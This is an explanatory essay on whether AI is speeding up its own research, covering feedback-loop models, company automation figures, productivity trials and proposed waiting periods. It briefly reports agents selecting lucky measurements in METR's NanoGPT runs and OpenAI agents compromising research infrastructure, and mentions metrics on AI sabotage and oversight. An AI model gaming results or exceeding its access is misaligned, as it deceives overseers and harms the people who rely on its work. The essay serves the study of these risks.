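
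The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links of their loop, so a strong link can make up for a weak one, whereas in Tadepalli's model the slower of capability and efficiency determines the overall pace. Tadepalli's best estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both exceed the threshold of one, though efficiency only barely does. When the uncertain inputs vary across their plausible ranges, both returns exceed one in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, since the inputs are rough.

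Knowing exactly how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed one, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Existing estimates of how quickly AI becomes cheaper differ by a factor of ten.

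## What AI companies can observe, and what each figure shows

Estimates of feedback strength are rough largely because AI companies hold the data that would improve them. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the evidence on automated AI research was insufficient and depended on patchy, voluntary releases. The companies have published much more since then. Some of their figures measure activity, such as code written or hours of agent time, which is the easiest to count but the weakest evidence of progress. Others estimate uplift, meaning how much more work people get done with AI than without it. A few measure the outcome, which is how fast the models improve.

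### Code, agent time and spending

Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The amount of code added per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

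These two figures are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of engineers who mostly direct and review. If people still wrote 20% of eight times as much code, each engineer would write 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. For engineers to write less by hand than they did then, Claude's share would have to be above 87.5%, unless the two figures cover different sets of code.

Google's numbers have risen in a similar way. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. At Google DeepMind, AI was making 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). We can't use these percentages to rank the companies, because one measures new code and the other measures code changes. Both are also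 approaching 100%. Once AI writes 90% of the code, the share can rise by only ten more points, however much more useful the AI becomes.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that agents run for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person works, counting parallel agents and any helpers they start. Two agents that spend a day on the same dead end add two workdays to the agents' total, while a better agent that finishes the same job in half the time lowers it.

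Spending on agents has risen even more steeply. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers. According to Willison's description of the chart, the median was almost nothing in February, about $50 in April and about $150 from June into July, then jumped to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending could have jumped because the agents became more useful, the new model cost more to run, or both.

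Growth figures are also hard to interpret without a starting level. OpenAI announced that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.5% to 50%, or from 0.01% to 1%, which would still be a minor expense.

AI companies find most improvements by testing ideas, so OpenAI's August 2026 record for experiments per researcher is better evidence of progress than its agent-workdays. But a simple count of experiments gives a five-minute test the same weight as a week-long run, and agents with easy access to chips may run many tests that a careful person would skip.

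### How much faster people work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra tasks people took on because AI made them easier. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

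Staff were less sure that the model could work without them. In another survey from the model's system card, cited by METR (2026), only 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. The two surveys don't conflict, because a tool that can't do a job alone can still help a person get much more done.

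In a METR survey reported in May 2026 (Cunningham et al.), technical workers estimated uplift at between 1.4 and 2 times, less than Anthropic's staff estimated. The two groups did different work with different tools, and Anthropic's staff were rating their own company's model. Both organisations urge caution about their results.

METR has reason to be cautious because developers in its 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. In the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

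The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their usual speed but actually worked at 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their reported fourfold gain would actually be about 2.7-fold. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error, because the people and the work were different and the agents of 2026 are far more capable. But an error of this size is plausible whenever people judge their own speed.

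The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so as a measurement of AI it is now mainly of historical interest. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The new estimates suggested a speed-up, but they probably missed some of the work where AI helped most, and METR decided to change the study's design.

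A trial could instead compare a new model with an older one. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial that measures the value of additional capability. Fewer people should refuse to take part, because everyone would have some AI. Such a trial would also measure the gain from a better model, which is used in the feedback calculation, rather than the gain from having AI at all. To meet their threshold of 15% per ECI point, a model five points better would have to double research productivity (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0). Even a fairly small trial might detect a difference that large. The company would have to measure completed research, though, because faster coding alone would not double research output.

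### How fast the models improve

Anthropic cites time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete, as evidence that progress has sped up. They used to double every seven months and now double about every four. But the three Claude models it uses as examples don't show this acceleration. Their horizon rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, a factor of about 22, and to twelve hours in the second, a factor of 8. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they show how much an apparent acceleration can depend on which models and dates one compares. Even a real acceleration could come from more staff and training compute rather than from AI.

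Google DeepMind has published the clearest case of heavy AI use without acceleration. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

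That last figure depends on how the company defined full autonomy. Huxiu reports that Google DeepMind counted a code change as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and that 11.9% of changes met this standard. The other 88.1% could therefore include both changes that needed three short clarifications and changes that an engineer largely rewrote. If the figures for authorship and autonomy cover the same changes, AI wrote about 79% of them under human direction. A breakdown by rounds of instruction would show how much help most of these changes needed.

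In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term in its wide sense, for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next ones. It also links this help to more frequent releases, but a company can release models more often without making them improve faster.

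AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points on an index every year. In the first year, people produce the whole gain. By the third year, the easy ideas have run out, so the same people produce only 9 points and AI supplies the other 6. The trend hasn't changed, but AI now accounts for 40% of the progress. Google DeepMind's October finding was about the trend, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what produces the gains.

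This explanation doesn't fully resolve the tension, because in October the company had attributed its best recent result to compute and organisation. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer evidence, or may have given more credit to the technology the company sells. An estimate of how fast the models would have improved without AI would help settle this, but Google DeepMind has not published one.

### Why the figures diverge

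The amount of code can grow eightfold at one company while capabilities rise steadily at another, partly because much of the additional code has little value. In METR's NanoGPT experiments, for example, two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make training faster, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the agents had been selecting lucky measurements. Newer models made real improvements, but only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the maintainer's standards for adding to the project. A company that counted every improvement its agents reported would overstate its progress.

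Some of the additional code comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as the exploratory tools Anthropic's staff build with Claude. Most of this work probably doesn't speed up development of the next model.

Compute has grown at the same time. If a company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, like the total stock, and its staff grows two- to threefold, its chips per employee increase by 10% to 65% a year. Experiments per researcher could then rise by up to 65% a year without help from agents, as long as the experiments stayed the same size.

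Finally, faster research takes time to show up in released models. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each one includes research from the six months that ended three months before its release. At the start of January, the company's research becomes twice as fast. The model released at the end of June includes work from October to March. Research ran at the old speed for the first three of those months, so the model improves by one and a half times the usual amount. The model released at the end of December is the first to show the full doubling. By then the company's activity figures have been high for a year, and one unusually good or bad model could still hide the change.

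### Comparing agents and people by cost

Activity and uplift are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. In July 2026, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, which compares people and agents by the cost of their improvements. An agent and a person both try to improve the same thing, such as the speed of a training program, and METR plots how much each achieves against total spending on labour, tokens and chips. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. The horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross.

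Suppose people gain 1% for every $2,500, as they roughly do on NanoGPT. An agent gains its first 1% for $1,000, but then finds fewer improvements and has reached only 1.2% after spending $3,000. People would also have reached 1.2% with $3,000, so $3,000 is the agent's horizon. A sensible company would stop the agent at about $1,000 and return to human labour. That would save it $1,500 on the first 1%, whereas running the agent to the horizon would save nothing.

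METR ran six long trials on NanoGPT, starting from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had horizons in the thousands of dollars. These amounts are small compared with what people have spent on the same problem, so METR concludes that agents working alone don't have a dramatic effect on NanoGPT's progress. People working with agents might still progress much faster than either could alone.

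The estimate for human work is uncertain because it rests mainly on interviews with two prolific contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work per 1% gain, which METR priced at $150 an hour. The agents' costs were probably higher than necessary, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs and the agents ran many of them wastefully. METR thinks a more efficient setup would save money without changing the horizons much or making the final program faster.

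The expenditure horizon has two advantages over the time horizon. It records the size of each improvement, whereas the time horizon normally counts each task as a success or a failure. It also includes the cost of experiments, which matters because compute is often the bottleneck, while the time horizon doesn't fix how much an agent may spend. But the expenditure horizon works only for problems with a clear score and fairly regular progress, so it wouldn't help to assess a choice between two research programmes. An agent's expenditure horizon also shrinks if earlier agents have already made the easy improvements, so a shorter one doesn't necessarily mean a weaker agent.

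If agents became more cost-effective than people at every budget, the curves would no longer cross, so there would be no horizon to measure. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, AI would have automated the field by many definitions, including Cotra's parity milestone. Researchers could then measure agents as they now measure people, by the cost of each additional 1%.

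### What companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover both the extent of automation and its consequences. One of these consequences is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets.

| Where the data come from | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability |
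| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and estimated gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of human checking; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; how compute is divided among uses; compute as a share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

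Several of these metrics are ambiguous on their own. A company may spend a larger share of its budget on compute because agents are replacing staff or because it is training a larger model. A fall in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but leading companies are still hiring quickly, and a company can automate while it expands. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increase, for example, that is much more worrying than either change alone.

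The recommendations for companies start with data that are easy to collect, such as staff surveys, headcount, how compute is divided and lists of what AI may do without approval. Automatic time tracking would take more effort and could intrude on privacy, but it would show whether the time agents save goes into checking their work or starting more projects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the metrics as lagging proxies for automation and notes that Chan and colleagues don't specify what value would be too high. The criticism about lag is only partly fair, because Chan and colleagues include tests of research ability as leading indicators of what AI could take over. The missing thresholds are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the metrics in a safety rule. But there isn't yet much data for setting them, which is a reason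 to start collecting it.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a different set of data, chosen to fill the gaps in their model of feedback.

| Data requested from companies | What they would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and agents, year by year | How fast research effort grows, and how much of it comes from agents |
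| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Growth in each kind of human labour |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Whether better algorithms can make up for scarce compute |
| Results on real training problems from agents, people and mixed teams at various budgets | What agents contribute alone, and what they add to people's work |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to research |

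Companies already have much of this information, since they must pay their staff and allocate their chips. The share of advances that AI produced is harder to establish. If a person suggests a direction, an agent devises the method and another person notices that the first result was wrong, the company needs a rule for dividing the credit. If it applied one rule consistently, changes in AI's share over time would be informative even if the share itself was arbitrary.

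The results companies choose to publish can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect companies to readily share strong test results for marketing and recruitment, and warn that companies could leave out weak ones. Fixed reporting dates and definitions would make selective reporting harder. For sensitive data, such as how companies divide their compute and AI's attempts to subvert research, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports and publish totals for the whole industry.

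Independent inspectors can also examine a company's internal evidence, but they may be unable to publish it or settle what it means. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it.

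### Five measures for placing a company

Five measures would be enough to show roughly where a company stands, without all of these data. They would cover the strength of its feedback loop and how much of the work still depends on people. Each measure has a range, and the values given here for the two ends are illustrative, except for the 15% threshold.

| Measure | Low end | High end | What it helps to place |
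|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research output from a better model, in a randomised comparison with the previous one | None | 15% or more per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, at several sizes of training run | Slower than growth in research effort | Much faster than growth in research effort | Strength of the loop |
| Division of research spending among staff, experiments and agents | Agents take under 1% | Agents take more than half | AI's weight in research |
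| Share of the efficiency gains in each new model that came from ideas AI proposed | Almost none | Almost all | Autonomy in judgment |
| Share of adopted work that nobody steered or corrected, with the rate of defects found later | A few percent | Almost all, with no more defects than in supervised work | Autonomy in execution |

Comparing the models would be the hardest of the five measures to run. Some teams would use the new model and others the old one to work on real research problems with equal compute, and the company would compare the improvements they found. It could do this for a few weeks after each major model finished training, before everyone switched to the new one. The other four measures need consistent records more than experiments. The defect rate would also require people to check a random sample of unsupervised work, because otherwise a company that stopped looking for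 defects would appear to have fewer of them.

Suppose that a company's new model scores five ECI points higher than its old one and raises research output by 40%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. In the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, this gives a feedback strength of about 0.44:

1 × (ln 1.40 / 5) × 6.5 ≈ 0.44

At this company, agents use 8% of the research budget, AI proposed the ideas behind 30% of the efficiency gains, and 12% of adopted work needed no human steering. AI is helping the company improve its AI, but each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and people still do most of the judging.

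A year later, the next five-point improvement raises research output by 75%. If the return to research is still 1, the feedback strength is now about 0.73. AI still proposes about 30% of the successful ideas, and people still steer most of the work. The loop has become much stronger, although AI's autonomy has hardly changed and it may have written 90% of the company's code throughout.

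## Does a weak early loop already count?

AI can write nearly all of a company's code while the company's feedback loop is still too weak for progress to speed up by itself. Several people in or close to the industry think such a loop already matters, and some call it recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that existing AI tools would help people create better AI. He granted that this differs from a system that updates its own code autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI had probably begun working towards fully automated research a few months earlier, according to *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, a commentary on the essay.

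Favaro and Clark argue that the loop matters even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that the automation of AI research will come as one recognisable event. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that "in some important sense it is already happening".

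Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. AI shortens some of the steps in building the next model.
2. The next model shortens them more.
3. The gains compound, so that each improvement helps to bring about others.
4. Compounding matters even while people are still in the loop.

Most critics accept some version of each premise. They disagree about how large the effects are and how long they will last.

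### Is it only better tools?

AI clearly shortens some steps. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, a successful machine learning researcher said that models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. But older tools such as spreadsheets also save time, and nobody thinks they started an intelligence explosion. Some observers compare using AI in a workflow run by people to replacing paper with spreadsheets, or machine code with modern programming languages.

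AI research also has an example of a powerful tool that didn't start a self-improvement loop. Eric Drexler recalls in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that researchers once worked out by hand the calculus needed to train each type of neural network. A program called Theano automated this work. Theano and its successors opened the field to many more people and helped start the deep learning boom, but the networks people trained with Theano couldn't improve it.

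Unlike a spreadsheet, a coding agent improves when AI does, and some of its work goes directly into the next model. One workshop participant at a frontier AI company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train, which was far more than he could have created himself. The comparison with spreadsheets is therefore a good answer to someone who cites only the time AI saves, but it doesn't address the claim that each model will save more time than the last.

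### Does each model help more than the last?

Recent models have become much more useful for research. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier, though another Claude model judged the results. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

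Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, doubts that such gains will make models much better at building their successors. Agents can reduce a model's test loss, which measures its errors in predicting text it hasn't seen, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. In post-training, he writes, more than 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Agents do best with a single measure of performance, while the best researchers keep track of many at once. Lambert was a doctoral student during the excitement about AutoML, which was supposed to automate the design of neural networks, and says it never changed his job.

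In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. The three researchers still take recursive self-improvement seriously, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

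The second premise can still hold despite these objections, because it requires the next model to help more with some steps, not all. AutoML could search through network designs even though it couldn't investigate why a training run had crashed. An agent can also speed up a training program without being able to write a publishable paper. But if each new model helps mainly with work that is easy to check, other steps will soon become the bottleneck. The premise is well supported for the models of 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't show it will hold for their successors.

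### Do the gains compound?

Lambert calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because he expects more of the gain to be lost as companies add agents and compute. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Similar models also tend to produce similar solutions, so the thousandth agent adds much less than the tenth. People will keep competing over which projects get compute, which Lambert considers a small but permanent source of friction.

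He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential. This may contradict Favaro and Clark less than it seems to, because the shape of progress depends on what one measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points each time training compute grows tenfold. If models gained 15 points every year, their scores would form a straight line, even though the combination of compute and algorithmic efficiency behind them was growing tenfold a year. Efficiency gains can therefore compound while capabilities appear to improve at a constant pace.

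Drexler thinks improvement compounds, but without a "self" that improves itself. Many specialised tools each make some part of research easier, and people carry the gains from one part to another. For example, newer methods of choosing training settings often need a tenth of the compute it takes to try every combination on a grid. Researchers can use the saved compute for other experiments, some of which lead to better tools. Drexler concedes that "relaxing a single bottleneck yields only incremental change", and adds that removing all of them would mean a revolution.

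The lack of a single self doesn't affect the growth calculation, which depends on how much research effort rises when algorithms improve, whoever passes the gains along. It matters more for the risk of losing control. Drexler argues that a network of open, steerable tools is as useful as one autonomous agent and less dangerous. Someone who accepts this could agree that AI is already improving recursively and still reject the traditional fears about it.

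To consider how much automation might add, Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people at a single company make algorithms about four times as efficient each year. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as many improvements, algorithms would become 40 times as efficient each year, which Ball thinks unlikely. The factor would be 8 if automation doubled the gains, and 4.8 if it increased them by only a fifth. In the most pessimistic case, there are no extra gains to find, and companies only find the same ones sooner.

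### How much a loop below one adds

The elasticity model by Cunningham and colleagues can be used to estimate what a weak loop is worth. When progress is steady, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate equal to the return to research times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort grows partly because of outside inputs, such as staff, chips and larger training runs, and partly because better algorithms make the models better researchers. Write *g* for the growth rate of efficiency, *x* for the growth in research effort that comes from outside inputs, *r* for the return to research, and *k* for the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Then

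g = r × (x + k × g)

The feedback strength, ρ, is r × k. Solving for *g* gives

g = r × x / (1 − ρ)

Without the loop, *g* would be r × x, so a loop with a strength below one multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − ρ). Following a single improvement gives the same result. If outside inputs make algorithms 1% more efficient and ρ is 0.56, the better models eventually add another 0.56%, then 0.31%, then 0.18%, and the total approaches 2.3%.

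The table assumes that efficiency would triple every year without the loop. The table is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the feedback strength well and that strength is unlikely to stay constant.

| Feedback strength | Basis | Growth multiplied by | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loop | 1 | 3-fold |
| 0.17 | Fourfold staff gain; labour has an exponent of 0.3, the low end of Redwood Research's range | 1.2 | 3.8-fold |
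| 0.31 | The same, with Redwood's central exponent of 0.55 | 1.4 | 4.9-fold |
| 0.56 | Original calibration by Cunningham and colleagues | 2.3 | 12-fold |
| 0.75 | Invented | 4 | 81-fold |

The effect rises steeply as the strength approaches one. Compute or data would probably run short before a company reached an 81-fold gain in a year, and the loop would then weaken. But growth can speed up greatly before the loop becomes self-sustaining. If Ball's factors of 4.8, 8 and 40 were long-run rates, they would correspond to strengths of about 0.12, 0.33 and 0.62, so even the factor he considers unlikely doesn't require a strength above one.

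With a strength of 0.17, five years of algorithmic progress would take about four years and two months. With a strength of 0.56, it would take about two years and two months. The first speedup would be hard to notice, but the second would leave much less time for testing models and writing laws. The calculation covers only algorithms, so progress from bigger training runs would not speed up by the same factor.

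A weak loop still depends on growth from outside, because it has nothing to multiply if *x* falls to zero. A limit on chips would therefore restrain a weak loop much more than a self-sustaining one.

### Why the full effect takes time

The multiplier describes a rate that growth approaches over several years, as each improvement works its way round the loop. Suppose that a loop suddenly switches on, outside inputs triple every year, the return to research is 1, and twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If *M* is the long-run multiplier, then after *t* years growth has risen to

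M / (1 + (M − 1) × 3^(−t))

times its old rate. For a strength of 0.56, growth is 1.6 times as fast after one year, 2.0 times after two and 2.2 times after three. If twice the effort produced improvements only about 1.4 times as fast, but the return to research stayed the same, each of these steps would take twice as long. The formula also leaves out the months a company needs to train each successor.

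A real loop takes effect gradually, and coding agents have done much of the work at AI companies only since 2025, so a company may have a loop of moderate strength and not yet see most of its effect. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up is compatible with such a loop, a very weak one, or none at all. At a strength of 0.17, the loop would raise the yearly gain in efficiency only from 3-fold to 3.8-fold, which is a small increase compared with the range of published estimates of that gain, from 3-fold to 10-fold.

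### The word, the effect and the response

People who ask whether a weak loop "counts" may be asking whether the term "recursive self-improvement" applies to it, how large its effect is, or what anyone should do about it, and the answers can differ.

A weak early loop counts under the definition that includes any feedback, but not under those that require self-sustaining acceleration or full autonomy. Altman's term "larval" implies that the present loop will develop into something much stronger, because larvae normally grow into adults. Amodei avoids that implication in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and uses "full RSI" for models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

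The size of the effect is uncertain even for the present loop, and the loop's future is harder to predict. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities. AI could take over more and more of the research until progress explodes. It could take over the research but find too few improvements for progress to keep accelerating. It could leave some steps to people, who then limit the pace. Or people could keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, in which case progress might be very fast but would still depend on them. A feedback strength of 0.56 today is compatible with all four.

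More data might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away evidence that favours the other. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In the elasticity model, tripling the growth of algorithmic efficiency alone would require a feedback strength of 0.67.

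Whether to act now depends partly on the risks a weak loop can already create. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People were still setting the company's research priorities. Agents with enough access and too little supervision can cause this kind of harm whether or not their work is making progress accelerate.

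### Early triggers and false alarms

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that experts agree that recursive self-improvement is a security risk but disagree about which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. If the trigger for such a response is too sensitive, companies will interrupt useful research needlessly, and people may ignore the next warning. If it is too hard to set off, the response may come after most of the acceleration in AI research has happened. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside the company.

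Even a public acceleration could be easy to miss. Ball compares it to two sports cars passing a bystander, one at 200 miles per hour and the next at 300. The difference is huge to the drivers, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars. Ball expects that pundits could look at a real acceleration and conclude that the promises about automated research were empty.

It makes sense to require less evidence for light policies than for burdensome ones, and mandatory tracking is among the lightest. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". If tracking is required and the loop then dies out, companies will have spent some staff time and disclosed some information they would rather have kept private. If the loop continues, governments will have several years of records to judge the change by. Tracking prevents nothing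 by itself, though, and a law would have to specify the metrics, or each company could publish whichever ones suited it.

Amodei's essay of November 2026 goes further and proposes a speed limit. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because the wait starts whenever a company finishes a strong enough model.

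*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

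The elasticity model gives another rough estimate. Suppose that models improve continuously and that every improvement has to wait before it can contribute to research. With a strength below one, the wait doesn't change the long-run growth rate. It eventually puts progress behind schedule by

delay = wait × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Feedback strength | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
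|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 0.56 | 18 days | 76 days | 115 days |
| 0.80 | 56 days | 240 days | 360 days |

This pattern is useful when nobody knows how strong the loop is. A 60-day wait delays progress by less than two weeks if the loop is weak, but by months if it is strong. When the reproduction number is above one, the wait also limits how fast progress can accelerate. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, adding two months would raise the minimum doubling time from 1.9 to 2.5 years.

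A company could easily weaken the rule by replacing one large upgrade with several small ones and arguing that none had "significantly greater" capabilities. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

Even a strict version would provide less time than Amodei wanted. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. He compares the situation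 to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

Lifland also prefers a pause, to leave time for negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Favaro and Clark would like the world to have the option, but point out that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. It also needs a way to verify that other developers have stopped. A false alarm would do far more harm with a pause than with a waiting period, since a pause holds back progress just as much when the loop is weak as when it is strong. Present estimates of feedback strength are too low and too uncertain to support a pause, so the case for one has to rest on how bad a strong loop could be and how little warning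 there might be.

A waiting period can also be useful even if it doesn't delay superintelligence by much, because it gives a company and outside evaluators time to test a model before the model starts writing code and training data for its successor. Sixty days might be enough to find some faults that would otherwise carry over into the next model. The wait has to be long enough for these tests, and it would be worth having even if the feedback strength turned out to be 0.1.
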